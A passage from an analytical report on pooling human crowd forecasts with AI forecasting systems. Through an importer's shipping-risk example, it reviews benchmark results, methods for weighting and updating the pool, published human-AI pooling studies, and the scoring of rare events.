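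If they agreed, 13 such bots out of 100 forecasters would be enough to set the median, and in a pool of 900, 40 could do it. Ten bots out of 100 wouldn't have a majority of the weight, but they could still move the median substantially. If all ten forecast 60% and the other 90 forecasts were spread evenly between 70% and 90%, the median would be 72%, compared with 79% under equal weights.

Metaculus avoids the problem because it excludes bots from all its aggregates by default, and it labels any aggregate that includes them. An importer with a mixed pool of people and bots can apply recency weights to the people's forecasts only, then combine the result with the bots' pooled forecast, using a weight that doesn't depend on who updated last.

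It also helps to date an AI forecast by the newest evidence it used rather than the time of the run. If a run on Friday found no articles published after Tuesday, its forecast counts as three days old.

### Early and late in a question's life

The best weight for the AI forecast may also depend on how soon the question closes. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, found that their system did better relative to the crowd soon after a question opened, and that the crowd did better near its close. A plausible reason is that people respond faster to late news than a system that has to find and interpret articles.

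Newer AI benchmarks are poorly suited to checking this. Metaculus's FutureEval bot tournaments compare forecasts at a single moment for each question. On ForecastBench, each system gives only one forecast per market question, according to *The Copier Line*.

Human methods show a similar pattern. Atanasov and colleagues cite a finding that ordinary prediction markets did worse than team polls when the outcome was months away, but about as well in the last few weeks. An importer with enough resolved questions could fit one weight for early forecasts and another for late ones. Splitting the record in two makes each weight about 1.4 times as uncertain, so it is only worth doing if the difference between the two weights is large.

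### Bots against Pros, season by season

The FutureEval tournaments show how quickly the quality of AI forecasts can change. In spring 2026, a team of ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots answered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It compared the Pros' median forecast with the median forecast of the ten best bots, which it had chosen based on the other questions.

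The scores are the bot team's Peer scores against the Pros, so 0 means equal accuracy. The first five rows come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last comes from Wilson's summer report.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
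| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significantly different from 0 |

When the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, the bot team typically gave it about 65% in Q2 2025 and 79% in spring 2026. The first four seasons showed no clear trend, and the intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been about −15 throughout. An importer who fitted a weight to that first year of results would have had no warning of the improvement that followed.

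The two teams' forecasts also became more alike, so the choice of weights between them matters less. Based on the intervals, the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025, on 93 questions, to 18 points in spring 2026.

The bots and the Pros had close average scores in spring 2026, but they were not interchangeable. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. According to Metaculus, the bots did better on questions that asked for a number (+3.5) and worse on yes/no questions (−2.5), though these samples are small. Nine of the ten individual Pros earned more total points than every individual bot. The importer has a single AI system, so the result for a team of the ten best bots may overstate how well that system would do.

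A forecasting method can fall behind quickly. Metaculus runs its own bots, with newer models each season but nearly the same prompt. One of them won the tournament in Q1 2025 and another came second the next quarter, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. A record labelled "AI" is therefore of little use without the system's name. One of these bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). Astral Codex Ten reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in a recent Cup.

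### Parity on ForecastBench

The ForecastBench results from July 2026 support the same conclusion, but the human forecasts in the comparison are older. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters' median. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If a system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a p-value of 0.14 or lower would occur 14% of the time by chance. The xAI and Google DeepMind systems may therefore still be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters, while the result for Cassi AI's system is closer to a tie.

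Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the first time a named system had done so. On questions from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on the new questions. The institute says this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

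Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases. It also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the benchmark's design makes copying easy. *The Copier Line* explains that each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and that systems see this price in the prompt. A system can score well by starting from that price and adjusting it for ten days of news. Pooling its forecast with the crowd's would then count the crowd's opinion twice. Parity on ForecastBench's market questions therefore doesn't show that the importer should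 weight the two sources equally.

### What change does to weights fitted on old questions

Suppose the importer fitted its weight when the AI system's typical error was 0.36 and the crowd's was 0.30. With an error correlation of 0.65, the best weight on the AI system was 25%. A new version then cuts the AI system's error to 0.30 while the correlation stays the same, so the best weight rises to 50%. If the importer keeps the old weight, the pool's Brier score is 0.078, compared with 0.074 at the best weight and 0.090 for the crowd alone. The old weight therefore misses about a quarter of the possible improvement over the crowd.

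In this situation, a short record from the new version can replace a long one from the old version. By the previous section's estimate, fitting a weight on n questions raises the pool's score by about 1/n of its value. After 19 resolved questions, a weight fitted only on the new version does as well on average as one fitted on thousands of questions with the old version.

A person's record stays useful longer than a bot's, because a bot may keep its name while running on a different model. Atanasov and colleagues identified top forecasters from three seasons of a tournament, each about nine months long, and groups of them were still more accurate in the fourth. But even for people, the gain from detailed records can be small. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second forecast alongside its Community Prediction, using a more sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user. On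 questions that resolved in 2021, this forecast scored 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

### Keeping the weights up to date

The simplest way to update a weight is to fit it on recent questions only. A shorter window keeps the weight more current but makes it noisier. Suppose 30 questions resolve each month and the best weight on the AI system rises steadily by 25 points a year.

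| Window | Error from chance | Error from being out of date | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14 points | 2 points | 14 points |
| 6 months | 8 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 12 months | 6 points | 12 points | 14 points |
| 24 months | 4 points | 25 points | 25 points |

A six-month window is about right here, and two years of data are worse than two months. If only five questions resolved each month, the best window would be about ten months.

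Another method adjusts the weight a little after each question resolves. If w is the weight on the AI system, p the pooled forecast, p₁ the crowd's forecast, p₂ the AI system's and y the outcome, the rule for a linear pool is

new w = w − 2 × step size × (p − y) × (p₂ − p₁)

If the 60% forecast has a weight of 25% and the crowd's 80% forecast has the rest, the pool is 75%. With a step size of 0.08, a strike would lower the 60% forecast's weight to 24.2%, because the crowd's forecast would have been closer, and no strike would raise it to 27.4%. The weight changes more without a strike because the pool is further from that outcome.

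The step size sets how quickly old results lose influence, and 0.08 gives the rule roughly the same memory as the six-month window. If the importer made the steps smaller over time, the weight would eventually stop adjusting to changes. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee for this kind of learning compares it with the best fixed weights, so it gives little assurance when the best weight keeps changing.

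When a new version appears, the importer can run both versions on the same open questions and measure how much their forecasts differ, without waiting for any question to resolve. The typical errors of two forecasters can't differ by more than the typical difference between their forecasts. If the old version's typical error was 0.36 and the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 2 percentage points, the new version's typical error on those questions must be between 0.34 and 0.38, so the old weight is still usable. If the forecasts typically differ by 15 points, the old record is weak evidence of the new version's accuracy.

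In that case the importer needs a starting weight from somewhere else. The previous section's compromise between a fitted weight and 50% works here too, with the weight fitted to the new version's few results. Public results can help adjust the 50%. Metaculus compares current models with Pros on a leaderboard that it updates between seasons (Metaculus, 2026). It also runs a small bot tournament every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). These results can show whether a new model is roughly level with good human forecasters or far behind, but not how much its errors overlap with those of the importer's own crowd.

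## Tests that combined human and AI forecasts

In published tests, a pool of human and AI forecasts has beaten the better of its two sources by about 5% at most, and in some tests it did worse. The importer already has the crowd's forecast, so it gains nothing from a pool that beats only the AI system. Several studies report large gains over the AI system alone, but these shrink or disappear when the pool is compared with the crowd or the market.

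### Statistical models and a paid crowd

The largest experiment predates modern language models. IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether statistical models could improve a human crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of one entry, the SAGE system, from April to November 2019. The 398 questions covered subjects such as elections, flu cases and oil prices. The 1,085 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half used SAGE, and the rest used a control platform that showed no model forecasts. Most of the models were simple ones that projected a data series, such as an interest rate, from its past values.

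The best version of SAGE gave each model forecast the weight of eight people of average skill on questions about a data series, and of four on other questions. The model's share of the weight falls as more people answer. On the strike question, a model at 60% that counts as four people would have 9% of the weight alongside 40 people at 80%, and the pool would be 78%. Alongside only three people at 80%, it would have 57% of the weight, the pool would be 69%, and the importer would wait.

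SAGE scored 0.3065, 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method on the control platform. Both scores use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Very little of this difference came from pooling people with models. SAGE's best version used forecasts from both its own forecasters and the control group, about twice as many people as the control had, and a better rule for averaging them. Applying that rule to the control group's forecasts accounted for 31% of the difference, and adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97%. Adding the model forecasts accounted for the last 3%, or about 0.001. On the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, adding that model's forecasts improved the pool by 2% to 3%, which was not statistically significant.

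The models helped more when few people had answered. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen people, the pool lost less accuracy if it included the models. The best model and the best human pool also did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. The gain from including the models was still small, partly because faulty data led to a few very bad model forecasts. The researchers tried to predict which model forecasts would be bad, but even late in the season their predictions were only somewhat better than chance.

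### GPT-4 and forecasting crowds

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues tested a system built on GPT-4 that searches for news, makes six forecasts and takes their trimmed mean. The questions came from five platforms, including Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold, and the human source was each platform's crowd forecast or market price. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. A linear pool with 80% of the weight on the crowd scored 0.146. Halawi and colleagues had chosen that weight on earlier questions, so the comparison is fair. The gain of 0.003 is as large as the standard error of the crowd's score, though the standard error of the difference is probably smaller because both scores come from the same questions.

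Nearly all of the gain seems to come from questions on which the crowd was unsure. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, about half the time, the system scored 0.238, the crowd 0.240, and an equal-weight average of the two 0.233. An improvement of 0.007 on half the forecasts is about 0.0035 overall, slightly more than the 80/20 pool gained on all of them. An importer using this system could therefore have ignored it whenever the crowd was confident, without losing accuracy. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, so averaging it with the crowd moved confident forecasts back towards the middle.

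Using one weight for every kind of question was also crude, because the gap between the system and the crowd varied. The system trailed the crowd by 0.045 on Polymarket and 0.019 on Manifold, but by only 0.004 on sports questions (0.175 against 0.171).

A weak AI system does little harm at a weight of 20%. Without its extra training and news search, the system's score went from 0.179 to 0.206 (higher is worse), but the pool's score only went from 0.146 to 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone.

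The gains in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* look much larger. The study used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 scored 0.17 alone and 0.13 when averaged with the median of the human forecasts. Claude 2's scores were 0.22 and 0.14.

But these are gains over the models. The study doesn't show that adding GPT-4 improved on the human median, because it gives no score for the median at the time of this test. The median had scored 0.19 shortly after the questions opened, and Schoenegger and colleagues say the later version used in this test was more accurate. By the formula for the linear pool, the human median alone beat its average with GPT-4 unless the two forecasts typically differed by more than about 28 percentage points.

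### Market prices

Alur and colleagues pooled their AIA system's forecasts with market prices on two sets of questions. The first set covers 322 actively traded contracts on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. They forecast each contract on five dates, for 1,610 questions in total. The second set is the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. For each set, they fitted a linear pool with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, choosing the weights that gave the best Brier score. To score each question, they fitted the weights on all the other questions.

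| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Pool | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 traded contracts, five dates each | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the traded contracts, the market was better than the AI system, and the pool was better than both. This is the strongest result in favor of pooling with a market, but it is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions. The five forecasts for each contract share one outcome, so a single event that the AI system got right and the market got wrong can count five times. Alur and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling questions and don't mention grouping them by contract. If the five forecasts were completely dependent, the interval for the AI system's weight, which ran from 12% to 47%, would be about 2.2 times as wide and would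 include zero. Leaving out one question at a time also keeps the other four forecasts of the same event in the data used for fitting, although this matters little when only one weight is fitted.

The second result doesn't test pooling properly, because the AI system had almost certainly seen the market price already. In a separate experiment on the same 76 questions, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and the AI forecasts used in the pool also scored 0.075. Since the AI forecasts already included the price's information, pooling counted it twice, and the market's small weight doesn't mean that the price had nothing to add. For the 322 contracts, the report doesn't say whether the system saw prices.

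The newest test, *ForecastGym* by Tao, Li and Fan (2026), found no gain from combining forecasts. The researchers chose 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, and saved web search results for each every two days from September 14, 2026. After 144 of the questions had resolved, four language models forecast from the saved results. The researchers removed any result that showed the question's market price, so the models couldn't copy it. The table gives the scores on the last collection date before each event.

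| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| 50% models, 50% market | 0.189 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The pool did better the more weight it gave the market, but the market alone did best. Averaged over all collection dates, the 80/20 pool came closer, scoring 0.200 to the market's 0.199, but was still slightly worse.

The models were as well calibrated as the market, so recalibrating them would not have closed the gap. Their resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't, was only about half the market's. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the four models, then reviewed the cases where a model was furthest behind, this time with the outcomes provided. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. For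 example, every search result about one new album projected first-week sales of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. In such cases the models are like the forecaster in the union example who doesn't know the result of the vote, and the best weight on them is zero.

The models were sometimes ahead of the market. One question asked whether a game or film's average review score would be above 90. Scores above 90 appeared the day after its release and the models' forecasts rose sharply, while the market stayed below 50%. But such cases were too rare to make the models' disagreements with the market useful on average. Tao and colleagues simulated a trader who bet on a model's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than 5 points. The trader lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model, when selling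 at the next collection date. Part of the loss was trading costs, but prices also tended to move away from the model's forecast.

The test had only 144 questions, too few to rule out a small gain from pooling. More than half the questions were about sports results, where the models were within 0.004 of the market. The models also read only short extracts from a single search service and couldn't search further. One model scored 0.218 with that service and between 0.212 and 0.255 with others, so a system with better search might find information that the market forecast doesn't reflect.

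### Why the market tests disagree

The difference may partly come from how each AI system got its news. Halawi and colleagues and Alur and colleagues both ran their searches after the questions had resolved and tried to exclude later articles. Tao and colleagues tested this approach on 60 questions by repeating earlier searches after the questions had resolved, using the search services' own date filters. Depending on the service, the filtered results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. One model scored 0.224 on the search results saved before the questions resolved and 0.080 on the filtered results from the service that leaked the most.

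A leak of this kind looks the same as a gain from pooling, because it gives the AI system information that the market didn't have. Alur and colleagues blocked some websites to reduce leaks, and estimated that 1.65% of search results still contained later information. On ForecastBench, the system's score worsened by 0.0007 when they assumed it had no skill on any question with five or more suspicious results. That is much smaller than the gain of 0.005 on the traded contracts, but they didn't repeat the check on those contracts.

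Alur and colleagues' live test from August 2025, described earlier, rules out leaks. On the 64 markets that closed, the AI system had a Brier score of 0.100, better than the market's 0.111. They don't report a score for the two forecasts combined, but an equal-weight average would have beaten both if the forecasts typically differed by more than 15 percentage points. On the 1,750 markets that were still open, they differed by 23 points. This suggests that a strong system can add information to a market price, though 64 markets are too few to be sure, and forecasts may be closer together on markets that are about to close.

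Published scores can also be used to estimate the correlation between the human and AI errors, which determines the best weight. The pool's score indicates how far apart the two forecasts typically were, and the correlation can be calculated from that distance.

| Test | Typical difference | Error correlation | AI adds nothing above | Best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 24 points | 0.83 | 0.91 | 23% |
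| Alur and colleagues, traded contracts | 21 points | 0.82 | 0.94 | 33% |
| Tao and colleagues | 18 points | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0% |

The first two weights are close to the ones the researchers fitted. In the third test the correlation is above the threshold, though with 144 questions the true correlation could easily be slightly below it. The importer would reroute the cargo in all three cases, because pooling 80% and 60% gives 75%, 73% or 80%. Equal weights would bring the pool down to the importer's 70% threshold.

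Douven argues that a panel of people who each answer once is a much easier benchmark than a market, where traders keep reacting to news and to each other. The same AI system may therefore deserve more weight when the importer combines it with a small panel's forecast than with a busy market's. None of these tests pooled an AI system with superforecasters, even though Alur and colleagues had both sets of forecasts for 498 questions.

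### Showing the AI system the human forecast

The importer could tell the AI system that the crowd's forecast is 80% and ask it to reconsider, instead of averaging the two forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the two approaches. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a forecast, told them the human median and invited them to revise, warning them that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong. Tao and colleagues showed market prices to Gemini 3.8 Flash in a trading simulation, and Alur and colleagues gave prices to their own system on the 76 ForecastBench questions.

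| AI system | AI alone | AI shown the human forecast | Average of the two | Human forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | not reported |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.205* | 0.199 |
| AIA system without search | 0.116 | 0.103 | not reported | 0.096 |
| AIA system with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | not reported | 0.096 |

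*This is the 50/50 pool of the market with all four models, not with Gemini alone.

Every AI system became more accurate after seeing the human forecast, but averaging the human and AI forecasts did better wherever both methods were scored. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant for both models, but their test counted three runs on each of the 31 questions as 93 separate results, so it overstates the certainty.

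The models responded sensibly to the human forecast. GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. Gemini moved about halfway to the market price and rarely copied it. On average, moving halfway is close to an equal-weight pool, but a model judges how far to move separately on each question, which only adds noise if those judgments are no better than chance.

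A weak system can also make good information worse. Without search, the AIA system that had seen the price scored 0.103, which was worse than the price itself. With search, it scored 0.075, much better than both the price and its blind forecast. A plain average of the blind forecast and the price would have scored about the same if the two typically differed by 25 points, and about 0.08 if they differed by 20. The result with search is the strongest evidence for showing a system the price, but averaging might have done as well.

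Averaging also keeps both options open, because the importer can still show the system the crowd's number after recording its blind forecast.

### Rankings, choices and mixed markets

Some studies combined people and AI on tasks other than stating the probability of an event. In the venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, adding the best human to the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the predictions worse. Teams of models, teams of people and a team of all the models and people also did worse than Gemini alone.

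This result is weak evidence about pooling probabilities, because the study combined rankings instead. It used methods such as the Borda count, which gives each venture points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. All rankings count equally, so a much weaker judge has as much influence as the best one. The comparison was also demanding, because the researchers identified Gemini as the best model only after seeing the results, and some of its lead was probably luck.

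Yáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Weighted Integration of Human and Machine Judgments for Superior Decision-Making*, had more success with a rule that takes confidence into account. People and language models saw two versions of a neuroscience study's summary and had to pick the one with the real result. The rule is a logistic regression with one input per judge, which is the judge's confidence, made positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. The regression learns how much weight to give each judge's confidence. This is nearly the same as the regression on log-odds that the importer could fit to its two sources.

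Teams of people and models did better than the models alone, even though the people were less accurate than the models. Yáñez and colleagues explain that such a gain requires judges whose confidence tracks their accuracy and who find different questions difficult. The task was to recognize the results of finished studies, so the gain may not carry over to forecasting events like a strike.

A market can also combine human and AI forecasts. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and trained software agents traded in the same markets on whether scientific findings would replicate. Each side's influence depends on how it trades, so nobody has to choose weights. The average error of the mixed markets was generally lower than or similar to that of human-only markets, though results varied by scientific field. The error was the mean absolute difference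 between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score, so a lower error could partly reflect more extreme prices.

Byun and Wilder's pool of human and GPT-5-mini forecasts, described earlier, predicted the size of experimental effects. Its squared error was about 3% lower than that of the recalibrated human forecasts.

### People who use an AI assistant

People can also decide for themselves how much weight to give the AI forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language-model assistant. One version of the assistant followed the advice of superforecasting research, and another was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

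Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. People may have benefited more from the discussion or the background information than from the assistant's numbers, but Xu and colleagues note that the study doesn't isolate the cause. The study also measured the gain against people with a weaker assistant, so it doesn't show that people with a good assistant beat the assistant's own forecasts. The importer would need that comparison before paying for both.

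SAGE's experiment found much less benefit. It randomly assigned people to see only charts of past data, charts with a model forecast, or charts with a forecast they could adjust. Average scores differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations between the three groups, and a control group that saw no charts or models did better on average than any of them. The model forecasts helped only the more skilled forecasters, and people who could adjust the forecasts rarely did. When Benjamin and colleagues pooled the forecasts of people who had seen the models, the pool was 6% more accurate than one from people who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

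The two experiments used different assistants and got different results. SAGE showed people a simple projection of a data series, which a person can read off a chart, while the other experiment gave them a language model, which can explain its reasons and answer questions.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments covering many kinds of task and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did better than that benchmark when the people outperformed the AI system, and worse when the AI system outperformed the people. A likely reason is that people who know the subject can tell which advice to ignore, while people who know less than the AI system overrule it when it is right.

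Most of those experiments weren't about forecasting, and in most of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. A fixed pooling rule keeps people from overruling the AI system on a whim, but it doesn't catch cases where the system has misread the question. The importer can guard against both problems by checking the AI system's reasoning for mistakes, such as a wrong resolution date, and then letting a formula set the weight.

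### Gains over the better source

The table lists the tests that pooled human and AI judgments. Scores are Brier scores unless otherwise noted. All of the pools are weighted averages of the forecasts, except those for the venture rankings, the neuroscience choices and the mixed markets. None of the tests with language models compared linear and log pools of the human and AI forecasts, or extremized the result.

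| Test | Rule | Better source alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues, data-series models | Model counts as four or eight people | Human pool | 2–3% better | Small, not significant |
| *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, GPT-4 | Equal weights | Unknown, no score for the human median | 0.13 | Unknown |
| Halawi and colleagues, all questions | 80% crowd, 20% AI | Crowd, 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.003 |
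| Halawi and colleagues, crowd at 30–70% | Equal weights | AI, 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.005 |
| Alur and colleagues, traded contracts | Fitted, 67% market | Market, 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.005 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | Fitted, 87% AI that had probably seen the price | AI, 0.075 | 0.079 | −0.004 |
| Tao and colleagues | 80% market, 20% AI | Market, 0.176 | 0.179 | −0.003 |
| Tao and colleagues | Equal weights | Market, 0.176 | 0.189 | −0.013 |
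| Byun and Wilder, survey experiments | Fitted weights | Recalibrated people, squared error 0.00524 | 0.00510 | 3% |
| *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* | Combined rankings | Best model, correlation 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Yáñez and colleagues, neuroscience results | Regression on confidence | Models | More correct choices | Positive |
| *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* | Trading in one market | Human-only market | Lower or similar absolute error | Zero to positive, varies by field |

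## Rare and distant events, where weights cannot be fitted

Weights, slopes and base rates are all estimated from resolved questions, and some kinds of event have hardly any. In the earlier example of the port shutting completely for a year, suppose the crowd puts the chance at 0.1% and the AI system at 5%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 2.55% and the log pool 0.72%. If the importer should act on any risk above 1%, it should act under the linear pool but not under the log pool, and it has no data for choosing between them.

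### What a record can show

Suppose the importer finds 100 old questions that the crowd put at 0.1%, and the true chance was 1% each time. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happened, which would make the crowd's record look perfect. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a chance of p or more takes about 3/p unrelated questions without a single event. That is 60 questions for the AI system's 5% but 3,000 for the crowd's 0.1%. A record can therefore show fairly quickly that 5% is too high, but it will rarely be long enough to confirm a chance as low as 0.1%.

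The base rate doesn't make up for the lack of past outcomes, because it depends on which cases you include. Including ports that closed because of war, for example, could make it several times higher.

Errors that matter for rare events barely change a forecaster's score. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.00008. It would take about 2,000 unrelated questions to distinguish that difference from chance, or about 1,100 with the log score. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the rule hardly penalizes forecasts at or near zero. For example, if the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% gets a better average Brier score than one who says 2.1%.

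This is because the Brier score in effect averages the loss from acting on a forecast over every possible threshold for action, from 0% to 100%. Less than 1% of those thresholds are between 0.1% and 1%, so errors in that range barely affect the score, even if the importer's threshold is there. Forecasts of quantities, such as the number of days a port stays closed, have a similar problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish between forecasts that treat extreme values differently.

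If forecasters are judged only on disasters that happened, the best score goes to whoever gives every disaster a 100% probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that even the most skillful forecasts are bound to look bad when judged only on extreme outcomes.

### When the choice of pool decides the action

Suppose a standby contract with another port costs $1 million for the year, and a closure would cost the importer $100 million without the contract and nothing with it. The contract is worth buying if the chance of a closure is above 1%.

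| Forecast used | Probability | Expected loss without the contract | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.1% | $0.10 million | Don't buy |
| Log pool | 0.72% | $0.72 million | Don't buy |
| Linear pool | 2.55% | $2.55 million | Buy |
| AI system | 5% | $5.00 million | Buy |

If the crowd is right, buying the contract wastes $0.9 million on average. If the AI system is right, not buying it costs an extra $4 million on average. An importer who believes that exactly one of them is right should therefore buy if the AI system has more than an 18% chance of being right. The linear pool passes 1% when the AI system's weight is the same 18%, but the log pool passes 1% only when that weight reaches 58%.

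The log pool's result also depends on small differences in the crowd's forecast that nobody can check. If the crowd had forecast 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the log pool would be 1.02% and the importer would buy. The linear pool depends mainly on the AI system's forecast, and would fall below 1% if that forecast were less than 1.9%.

The cost of a closure is also an estimate, and the pools lead to different decisions only if it is between $39 million and $139 million. Asking more experts about the cost may not help much. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts make many very large errors when estimating quantities, and used simulations to show that averages of such numbers may never converge.

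A large gap between sources doesn't always affect the conclusion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts by superforecasters and domain experts to assess whether faster science is worth the dangers it could bring. The experts' forecasts imply an annual mortality risk 18 times as high as the superforecasters', but both risks are too low to change the conclusion much. For human extinction, the experts' figure is 143 times as high, which plausibly does change it. With equal weights, a linear pool of two forecasts that far apart is six times as high as a log pool.

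### A lone warning or a well-founded near-zero

The argument for the linear pool is that it preserves a warning that only one source gives. With half the weight on the AI system's 5% forecast, the pool can't fall below 2.5%, however low the crowd's forecast is. This is right if the AI system has found an engineer's report on a cracked sea wall that nobody in the crowd has read.

The log pool is better if the crowd has good reasons for its 0.1%. The crowd may know that the port has four separate terminals and that no single accident could close them all. The 2.55% average would then come mostly from an AI forecast made without this information.

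Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) describe a similar choice in their reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had criticized superforecasting as a guide to extreme events. They say superforecasting is meant to catch most events with few false alarms, while Taleb's side puts warnings of systemic risk first and accepts many false alarms. They call the two programs complementary. For the importer, a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed closure $100 million. The 1% threshold already includes those costs, so choosing the linear pool because it leans towards the higher forecast would count them twice.

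The importer can instead test whether the 5% is a real warning by asking the AI system the same question about 200 other ports. If it gives 5% for all of them, it is predicting about ten year-long closures a year, which the historical record can easily contradict, and its 5% only means "unlikely". If it gives 0.1% for the others and 5% for this one, the importer should find out why. The reason could still be a bad one. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models news articles made their forecasts worse in some subject areas, partly because the models put too much weight on rumors.

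Evidence on whether the higher forecast tends to be right is mixed, and it comes from comparing two groups of people. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level, so the experts were closer. But experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where the superforecasters were closer.

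### Capping

Many bots cap their forecasts, for example by keeping them between 1% and 99%. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and found that, among prize winners, capping was the practice most strongly correlated with a good score (0.48). Of the top 15 winners, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the rest.

The result did not repeat in the spring 2026 survey, for which *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports a correlation of −0.03 across 41 bots. The spring and autumn correlations aren't quite comparable, because the spring one includes bots that won nothing. But when a survey compares 33 features, as the spring one did, there is about a 15% chance that at least one correlation will be as strong as the autumn one by luck.

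The log score's heavy penalty for confident mistakes is still a sound reason to cap forecasts. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% improves the average score if more than about 1 in 250 of the events that a bot puts at 0.1% happen. A bot that sometimes misreads questions could easily be wrong that often.

In a pool of rare-event forecasts, however, the cap can determine the result. The table applies different floors to the crowd's 0.1% and the AI system's 5%.

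| Floor | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55% | 0.72% |
| 0.5% | 2.75% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

With a floor of 0.5% or more, the importer would buy the contract under either pool. If both sources have a floor of 2%, no pool of them can be below 2%, so the importer would insure against every remote danger that anyone asked about. For a danger with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, it would pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

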